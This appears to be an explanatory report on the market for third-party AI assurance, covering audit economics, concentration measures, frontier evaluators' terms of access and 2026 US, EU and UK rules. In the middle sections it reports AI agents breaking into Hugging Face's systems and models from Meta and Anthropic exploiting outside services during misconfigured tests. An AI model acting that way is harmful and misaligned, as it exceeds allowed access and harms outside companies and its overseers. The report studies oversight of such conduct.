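# Third-party AI assurance: which market structure is likely and which is safest

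## What third-party AI assurance is, and how market structure is measured

Third-party AI assurance is the testing, auditing or certification of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, by a body that is neither the developer nor its customer. That body may be a company, a charity or a government institute. Developers hold most of the evidence about their own systems and keep much of it confidential, so outsiders need somebody with access to check whether a safety claim is true.

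Older industries have long had such checkers, including accountants who audit company books, surveyors who inspect ships and laboratories that test electrical goods. In company auditing, a few large firms came to do much of the work. AI assurance is still young, and its structure is not yet settled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) describes some policy proposals for an ecosystem of outside assessors and others for a single independent or semi-independent testing body.

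### What assurers examine

People use the word "audit" for many kinds of AI assurance work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of the literature on AI audits, notes that work called an audit often lacks independent oversight. Grouping assurance products by what the assurer examines is more useful than relying on that label.

A model evaluation measures what an AI model can do, or what it tends to do in given circumstances. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have run such evaluations on models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two bodies found safety problems that the developers fixed before releasing the models.

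An audit of a developer's practices covers the company as well as the model, including the company's records, decisions and public claims. Full audits of this kind hardly exist yet for frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. In a partial example, METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own to undermine the people who use it. METR examined Anthropic's methods, test results, descriptions of safeguards and deployment information. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

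A management-system certificate concerns an organisation's procedures, such as who is responsible for what and how it checks its own work. The international management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate under this standard from the certification company Schellman Compliance. The certifier examines how a company runs itself, so a company can hold a valid certificate and still release a faulty model.

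A product certificate applies to one named product. In March 2026, UL Solutions (2026), a US testing company, issued the first certificates under UL 3115, its own requirements for AI-based products. One went to a Qcells energy management system whose AI agent forecasts power supply and demand for data centres and coordinates equipment on site. Such certificates suit goods that stay the same after they leave the factory. But AI systems change often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

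### Why quality is hard to see

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good before paying for it and an experience good after using it, but still cannot be sure of the quality of a credence good after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the category of credence goods, with repair services as a typical case. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a driver whose car runs again after a repair, but who cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment.

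AI assurance fits this description closely. If a tester reports finding no dangerous behaviour in a model, the model may be safe, or the tester may have looked in the wrong places, and the report would be the same in either case. A year without an accident proves little, because the model may not have been used in the circumstances in which it fails. An accident is also weak evidence against the tester, since even a competent tester will sometimes miss a fault. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al., 2011) records this sense of the term as a quality that is "expensive to judge even after purchase".

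In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model of markets for credence goods, sellers have an incentive to be honest if a few conditions hold, one of which is that customers can either verify what kind of service they received or hold the seller liable for an inadequate one. Outsiders have little ability to do either in AI assurance. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators usually work under individually negotiated contracts, which often restrict what they may disclose, and that the standard of care for deploying frontier AI is legally unsettled. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the quality of goods and services in the country's AI assurance market as "currently unclear".

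A further difficulty is that, while drivers pay for their own car repairs, developers and philanthropy provide most of the money for AI assurance. The people who rely on the results include users, insurers, investors, policymakers and the many companies that build products on another company's model. Once a result is public, they can all use it for free, so each has reason to hope that another will pay for a more thorough test. A developer that pays for a test wants a result that others will believe. If they cannot tell a thorough test from a superficial one, the superficial one serves the developer just as well and costs less.

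### Rigour

Accounting research has a definition of quality that carries over to AI. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name this as one of the two most cited definitions. The other, from DeFond and Zhang (2014), equates higher audit quality with greater assurance that financial reporting is of high quality, which is harder to break into parts. Applied to AI testing, DeAngelo's idea gives a measure of rigour:

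rigour = P(the tester finds a fault that is there) × P(the tester reports it, once found)

Suppose tester A has excellent staff and finds 80% of the faults in the systems it examines, but reports only half of them because it is anxious to keep its clients. Its rigour is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Tester B is less skilled and finds 50% of faults, but reports 90% of them, so its rigour is 45%. The public is slightly better off with B, although anyone who compared the two on technical ability would choose A. Raising A's detection rate by ten percentage points would increase its rigour to 45%, while raising its reporting rate by the same amount would increase it to 48%.

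Detection depends on the tester's skill, time, methods and access to the system, while reporting depends on who pays the tester, who can dismiss it and what the contract allows it to publish. A change in market structure can therefore improve one and worsen the other. For example, a large firm might be able to afford better tools but also have more revenue at stake with a single client.

DeAngelo's definition concerned the probability as the market assesses it, whereas rigour is the true probability. For a credence good, the two can differ for years, because a tester that has become careless keeps its reputation until something goes visibly wrong. Rigour counts trivial and catastrophic faults equally, and it ignores false alarms, so a tester that condemned every system would score 100%. Nobody can observe rigour directly, because that would require knowing about undiscovered faults, but researchers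 can approximate it by planting known faults and counting how many the tester reports.

### Who pays, who chooses and who vouches for the tester

Under the client-pays model, the tested party chooses its tester and pays the fee. Brundage and colleagues call this "auditee pays" and see a significant risk that it reduces auditing to rubber-stamping. They list alternatives, such as payment by insurers, from a regulator-run pool, or from an industry levy, but recommend none yet because the evidence is limited.

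A client that can choose its tester can go opinion shopping, which means looking for the tester most likely to give a favourable result. Suppose a system has a serious fault, and three testers as rigorous as Tester B each have an independent 45% chance of finding it. A developer that hires one of them receives a clean report 55% of the time. If it may hire all three and publish only the report it likes best, the chance of at least one clean report is 1 − 0.45³, or about 91%. If it must publish all three reports, the chance that the fault stays hidden is 0.55³, or about 17%. Testers who share methods and assumptions will tend to miss the same faults, so their extra reports add less protection than this calculation suggests.

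A developer can usually shop for a favorable assessment more subtly, by asking several testers how they would approach the job and hiring the one whose plan looks least troublesome. Testers who expect this will make their plans less demanding. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers also currently have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their confidential information.

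Capture occurs when a tester, its overseer or its standards serve the tested party rather than the people who rely on the result. Payment is an obvious cause, but an evaluator that takes no fee still needs the developer's permission to see the next model, and Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could put that access at risk. Capture can also begin when the rules are written. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do. The Center warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

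Accreditation, a common remedy for poor or biased testing, is formal recognition by an authoritative body that a tester is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. It applies to the body that issues a certificate rather than to the developer or product being certified. Schellman, which certified Anthropic, holds accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. BSI, a British certification body, holds accreditation from that board and from its British and Dutch counterparts to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 (BSI, 2026).

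Accreditation covers only a stated kind of work, so accreditation to check management systems is no evidence that a firm can detect a model's ability to deceive. Accreditation for harder tasks needs agreed standards, most of which do not exist yet. The UK government considered accrediting AI assurance firms but judged the market too immature to benefit fully. It chose to work first towards professional certification or registration for the individuals who do the work.

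### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers hold most of a market. The simplest measure is the joint share of the largest firms, which has the advantage that an analyst needs figures only for those firms and for the total. Competition authorities generally prefer the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers:

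HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

In a market where four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index can distinguish between markets where the top firms have the same combined share. If four firms hold the whole market, the index is 2,500 when their shares are equal and 9,412 when one has 97 per cent and the others have 1 per cent each.

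*Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023 classes a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The FTC's chairman announced in February 2025 that the guidelines were still in effect. The example market, at 3,000, is well above this threshold. A market of five equal firms is also above it, at 2,000, while a market of six equal firms is just below it, at 1,667. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares, 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points in a market above 1,800, though the firms may rebut the presumption. These thresholds are meant for screening mergers and have no direct bearing on how many AI testers would be safe.

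Measured concentration depends heavily on how the analyst defines the market. Suppose AI assurance brings in £1 billion a year worldwide, tests for deceptive behaviour account for £10 million of that, and one specialist earns £8 million from those tests. The specialist has 0.8% of the whole market and adds less than one point to its HHI. In the niche for deception tests, it has 80% and adds 6,400 points. Both figures are correct, but the niche is the relevant market for a developer that needs a deception test, because it cannot use a firm that audits hiring software instead. The Department of Justice also accepts that a product can be defined as narrowly as a single brand or a specific version.

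The UK government counted over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market in 2024, with about £1 billion of gross value added and an estimated 12,500 employees. That count covers many kinds of service, and third-party firms are a relatively small part of it. For safety testing of frontier models, Brundage and colleagues found only a handful of specialist non-profits and government-backed institutes, with probably a few hundred full-time staff between them at most. Many of these organisations specialise further by type of risk. Geography also divides the market, since legal barriers may keep foreign auditors away from Chinese systems and Chinese auditors away from foreign ones.

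Market shares are hard to calculate for AI assurance. A government institute that charges nothing has no revenue to count, yet it may run some of the most important tests. Where shares are hard to measure, the Department of Justice accepts a count of significant competitors instead, and for frontier testing that count is often less misleading.

The likely market structure for AI assurance depends on costs, legal requirements and what paying clients want. Buyers who cannot judge quality may choose a familiar name, which favours large firms, or the cheapest certificate that regulators accept, which favours many lenient ones. The safest structure is the one that gives the most rigour and the least capture, with methods that keep up with the technology. Most of the benefit goes to people who are not the clients, and nothing in the market ensures that the likely structure will also be the safest.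 For instance, a second, independent test might catch faults that the first one missed, but a developer that already holds an accepted certificate has little reason to buy it.

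## Who tests frontier AI today, and on what terms

A frontier developer that wants an outside test in late 2026 has few suppliers to choose from, and perhaps only one or two for a particular question. Much of the public information about this market comes from Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions. They know the work firsthand, but their employers would gain if demand for audits grew.

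### The suppliers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the best-known private testers, studies whether developers are likely to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Brundage and colleagues put its staff at between 21 and 50 in January 2026. METR's website now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus leadership and policy teams, which brings the total above 32. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. Its donors include foundations, private individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, which is itself a state tester. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office.

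Apollo Research, which had 15 to 20 staff in January 2026, tests mainly for deception. Transluce specialises in tests that use a model's internal workings, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, runs cybersecurity tests. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs examine how well a model's safeguards withstand attack.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while METR and Apollo Research had at most about 70 staff between them. On these figures, the UK institute is the best-resourced evaluator. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has far fewer resources. Both government institutes belong to a ten-member international network that coordinates evaluations. State institutes publish little about individual tests, although the British one discloses more than the others.

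Larger firms have started to enter the market. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as one of the company's evaluators, alongside METR and SecureBio, and mentions early talks with several other organisations. A consultancy can add staff faster than a small non-profit, but it may also want to sell other services to the company it evaluates.

Brundage and colleagues judge that the existing organisations could not meet demand if every frontier developer asked for the most thorough kind of audit. Evaluators already choose between jobs, partly by how dangerous the system might be and partly by how much they would learn, for example from a kind of access that nobody has had before. A developer can therefore attract a donor-funded evaluator by offering new access instead of a fee.

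### The terms of an engagement

Outside testing normally starts with an invitation from the developer, because an evaluator needs its consent to examine confidential material. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives three reasons to invite an evaluator: to confirm the developer's own results, to add an independent method and to bring in missing expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with outside evaluators. Google DeepMind usually mentions outside tests without naming the tester, and as of January 2026 Meta, Mistral and xAI had invited outside evaluators less consistently.

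Most evaluators can only send inputs to a model and study its outputs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that developers rarely, if ever, gave evaluators training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a model was trained. Evaluators typically had a few weeks at most, and often only days, whereas certification in aviation takes months. Developers also limit how quickly evaluators can query a model, and sometimes change the model during the test, which can invalidate earlier results.

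The contract determines who controls publication, but the developer's influence can extend beyond the contract. In the pilot that led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR offered participating companies a "silent exit option". Such an option may persuade hesitant companies to take part, but it means readers see results only from companies that chose to stay. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and in some cases left out unflattering claims. It disclosed all of this and attributed its caution to needing good working relationships with companies.

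An evaluator that negotiates alone has little power to refuse such terms. In December 2025, Transluce, METR, RAND, AVERI, SecureBio, Princeton HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs founded the AI Evaluator Forum to coordinate on shared standards. The forum's initial statement is called AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues call it and similar initiatives promising, although individually negotiated contracts remain the norm. They want auditors and developers to disclose financial ties and use standard terms that prevent opinion shopping. They also want a waiting period for people who move between an auditor and a developer.

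A shared standard would let an evaluator turn down a poor contract with less fear that a rival will accept it, but only if rivals adopt the standard too. Neither Apollo Research nor Irregular was a founding member. Apollo Research instead set out its own rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

The people who write the standards also have ties to the companies. Former OpenAI employees founded AVERI to set standards for audits of AI models, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, and Brundage works at AVERI. Experience at a developer is useful for this work, but few people have it, so a strict ban on past ties to developers would shrink an already small pool of auditors.

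### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry by two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

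METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models over six days at OpenAI's premises. It needed the credits because the evidence included about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long. Three people could not read it all, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they found considerably less reliable than that of human researchers. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the model doing the analysis came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

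The credits gave OpenAI control over the pace of the work as well as its cost. METR could at first process 40 million tokens (units of text) a minute. OpenAI raised the limit to 180 million and later to 400 million at METR's request. A less cooperative company could have slowed the inquiry considerably without openly refusing anything.

OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans for preventing another. METR could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn from research use. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day (Fortune, 2026). METR had not seen that report beforehand, and the agreement did not cover checking its claims.

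Within those limits, METR obtained more evidence by pointing out what was missing. The original plan was for two days on site. After METR raised questions and wrote in its drafts where evidence was missing, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more data, increasing the number of records from about 285 to about 1,300. METR says the additional data greatly strengthened the report.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR could tell readers that, apart from the cases it noted, no redaction mattered to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected its decisions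 during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions.

OpenAI's help clearly raised the chance that METR would find what had happened. Its effect on what METR reported is harder to judge, since readers cannot see what a more confrontational evaluator would have written. The free credits were probably not the main source of pressure, because METR could have used donations to pay for computing time, at least once, but could not have bought the records or the right to enter the building.

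Evaluators also rely on a developer's staff to explain the data. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers during the Hugging Face inquiry. Such conversations are useful only if employees feel free to speak candidly, and a dispute at OpenAI two months later raised doubts about whether they do.

### One supplier and several incidents

In August 2026, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. According to CTV News, Meta said that Irregular, which was running the test, had misconfigured it and accidentally given the model internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in an outside service.

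Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems. All four happened in evaluations built by one partner, and each time a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, says Irregular managed tests that went wrong with models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Ticong's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular linked the Meta breach to the evaluation behind earlier incidents.

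The evidence that Meta and Anthropic shared a supplier is therefore good. The evidence that OpenAI used the same supplier rests on the automated summary. The Hugging Face break-in was a separate matter, because it grew out of experiments that OpenAI launched itself. News coverage has tended to conflate these events. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, describes all of them as arising in internal evaluations, which obscures the outside partner's role in Anthropic's cases.

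When several developers share a tester, one mistake can affect all of them. Had each developer used a different tester, a single misconfiguration would have affected fewer models and fewer outside companies. But a shared tester can correct the mistake for everyone at once, if somebody notices it.

One of Anthropic's four incidents dated from January 2026, but the company did not identify it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set while gathering material to share with METR, and then widened its search to about 481 million records. METR's request therefore led to the discovery of a fault in the first outside body's work before METR had examined anything.

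The developers, as well as Irregular, could have caught the problem. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the developers had taken so long to detect their models' behaviour and had not been monitoring the tests in real time. The UK AI Security Institute, a state tester, also reported a separate incident in its own testing of an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.

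### Criticism from a dependent evaluator

METR's work on Anthropic during October and November 2026 provides some evidence on whether an evaluator will criticise a company whose cooperation it needs. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The three METR researchers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

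The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made only minor changes in response to its comments and kept all their conclusions. This shows that a dependent evaluator can publish serious criticism, but not how often one will, because a vetoed review may never become known.

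The terms changed soon afterwards. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

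METR published two further assessments on November 5. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research and development (R&D). The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

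| Engagement | What METR could examine | Developer's power over the text | Effect on the published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face inquiry (August) | About 1,300 records, over six days on site | Redaction | Limited quotation, some figures removed |
| Anthropic, misalignment review (October) | The company's internal risk report | Veto and redaction | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
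| Anthropic, R&D assessment (November) | Extensive non-public data | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Most of the key evidence removed |

In these three cases, the published version left out more evidence when METR had seen more of the company's secrets. Developers have legitimate reasons for withholding evidence, and an evaluator who has seen it can still report a conclusion. But readers cannot check the reasoning and have to trust the evaluator's judgement, so the evaluator's independence matters more.

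In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks that independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks these connections would probably disqualify METR under the rules for accountants, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

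Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its criticisms of Anthropic's risk report. Those criticisms are evidence against the idea that social ties prevent METR from reporting bad news, but they don't affect the point about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank supervisor's power comes from the state, and the bank cannot end the arrangement when it dislikes a finding.

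## Laws and agreements that create demand for AI auditors

Most outside testing of frontier models has been at the developer's invitation. Illinois has now made annual audits compulsory for the largest developers, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. California has begun to regulate auditors but does not require developers to use the ones it designates. These measures differ in who may do the audits and how soon they must start, and these differences could affect the structure of the market as much as the amount of new demand does.

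### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

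The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls. Much of compliance consists of following a safety framework that the developer writes itself, which sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer will do about them. An auditor could therefore find full compliance with an undemanding framework. The audit covers the company's practices, although the auditor may have to test a model to find out whether a safeguard works.

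The developer chooses the auditor, so this is the client-pays model, but the auditor must meet two requirements. It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that comes from company accounting and has no settled equivalent in frontier AI. It must also have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, which a few small evaluators have. An accounting firm could more easily meet the standards requirement and METR the competence requirement, so joint teams are likely.

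The Act relies on disclosure to discourage lenient audits. According to *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that also covers the Illinois bill, the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The auditor's report must list the methods used, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A developer that wants a finding removed therefore has to persuade the auditor before the report is final.

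A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have the audit done, and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The fine alone might not deter a company from skipping an expensive or embarrassing audit, though openly breaking the law would have other consequences. Illinois has not created a licence for AI auditors, so the developer will judge first whether a candidate is competent, and the attorney general can challenge that judgement later.

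### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two connected laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that the state designates as expert. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit before developing or deploying AI, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to "new audit requirements".

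SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state's Government Operations Agency then has a year to decide how auditors may apply and what they must show. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an AI auditor broadly, as a person, partnership, academic institution, non-profit or corporation that conducts a certain kind of audit. Designation as an IVO is harder to obtain. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise in assessing risk, its technical staff and its handling of conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation for reasons such as misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses.

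An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rule bars a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor may still be lenient to keep the client. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year. Without breaking the rule, a lenient auditor that keeps the client for five years would earn $10 million, while a strict one that loses the client after the first report would earn $2 million.

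An IVO must also have no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses. The agency will have to decide how this applies to an evaluator that works on a developer's premises, uses its equipment or accepts its free computing credits, as METR has done. A strict reading could rule out the arrangements that have given outsiders their best evidence so far.

The scheme is voluntary, but litigation may give developers a reason to pay for an assessment. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. Developers that expect to do well therefore have a reason to buy such an audit, while those that expect unfavorable findings have a reason to avoid creating a record of them.

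The agency must set up working groups on standards and criteria, with members including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies know their systems best, but letting them help choose the criteria for their own auditors creates a risk of regulatory capture. The legislature dropped a provision in an earlier version of the bill that would have given this work to a seven-member commission with two seats for AI businesses. It also dropped a provision that would have created a separate, advanced safety standard for IVOs to apply.

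AB 1405 applies to a wider group of auditors. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), its register of auditors must open by January 1, 2029, and from then on nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors will pay an annual fee, supply information for publication and show their registration number in advertisements. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

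The rules on moving between auditor and client became looser as the bill progressed. An earlier version would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. The final version bans job-seeking during the audit, along with any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. The looser rules keep more former employees of developers available as auditors but weaken independence somewhat.

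Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the Act's reporting and independence rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The exemption avoids regulating accountants twice, but it also makes it easier for them to enter the AI auditing market.

Registration fees could burden small evaluators more than large firms. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an agency estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover the lower figure and 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000 a year. That would be a minor expense for a large accounting firm but a significant one for an evaluator with 15 staff. The state could avoid the problem by scaling fees to auditors' size or funding the scheme from general tax revenue.

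### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the Trump administration on September 29, 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that includes internal controls, outside assessment and review by an independent board committee. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding," and the administration announced no means of enforcement. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

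The accord originally had no deadlines, but on December 3 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

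The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that those auditors would check. An auditor could use the month to plan, but its client might also want help writing the standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic's management system and would gain from strict qualifications for auditors. But Desai is right that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

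Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted in September that the accord named no auditors, and the December list of deadlines names none either. Companies that already work with evaluators, as Anthropic does with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, could put one of them forward. METR takes no money from AI companies, so its reviews would count only if "hire" were read broadly enough to include unpaid work. A signatory without an evaluator had 28 days from the December meeting to find one, agree on the scope and sign a contract, although it had known about the commitment since September.

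### Congress, the EU and the UK

A federal law could replace this mixture of state rules and promises. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. CAISI, the federal testing body, would license the IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, review their results and discipline those that break the rules.

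CAISI would also continue to evaluate AI systems itself, which would help it recognise poor evaluations by the organisations it licensed. But it is a small body, and supervising auditors would leave its experts less time for testing. The draft's prospects looked poor at the end of September, when Duball described Congress as at an impasse and reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

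In the European Union, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to use outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet the EU AI Act's obligations for the most capable general-purpose models. Those obligations took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Signatories find their own evaluators rather than relying on the notified bodies that certify products under EU law. The evaluators must have relevant expertise, experience in testing models and adequate information security.

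The code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process. The second is when it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The second exception allows for a shortage of evaluators, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

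The British government's 2025 roadmap does not require anyone to buy assurance. It considers three ways to raise quality, which are accrediting firms, certifying or registering individuals, and certifying the processes that assessors use. The government chose to begin with individuals and planned a consortium to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework. People keep their personal credentials when they change jobs, so two qualified people can leave a large firm and start a small one without waiting for a new accreditation. However, credentials do little about commercial pressure, since a qualified assessor may still have a manager who wants to keep the client.

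### How the wording affects the market

| Instrument | Who must or may have an audit | Who picks and pays | Who can do the work | Who oversees the auditors | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million (must) | Developer | Independent third party with demonstrated competence | No licensing body | From January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Any developer or deployer (may) | Assessed party, at market rates | IVOs | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by January 2028 |
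| California AB 1405 | Creates no duty to have an audit | Client | Registered auditors | The same agency, with the accountancy board for accountants | Register due by January 2029 |
| White House accord | Six signatories (promised) | Signatory | Not defined | Nobody | Hiring by December 31, 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers (must) | Developer | Licensed IVOs | CAISI | Draft only |
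| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models (must, with exceptions) | Developer | Qualified independent evaluators | No licensing body | In force |

Of these, the accord creates the market that is easiest for new suppliers to enter, because a security consultancy, an accounting firm or a university laboratory could each call itself an external auditor. That should bring in many competitors, but Desai points out that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

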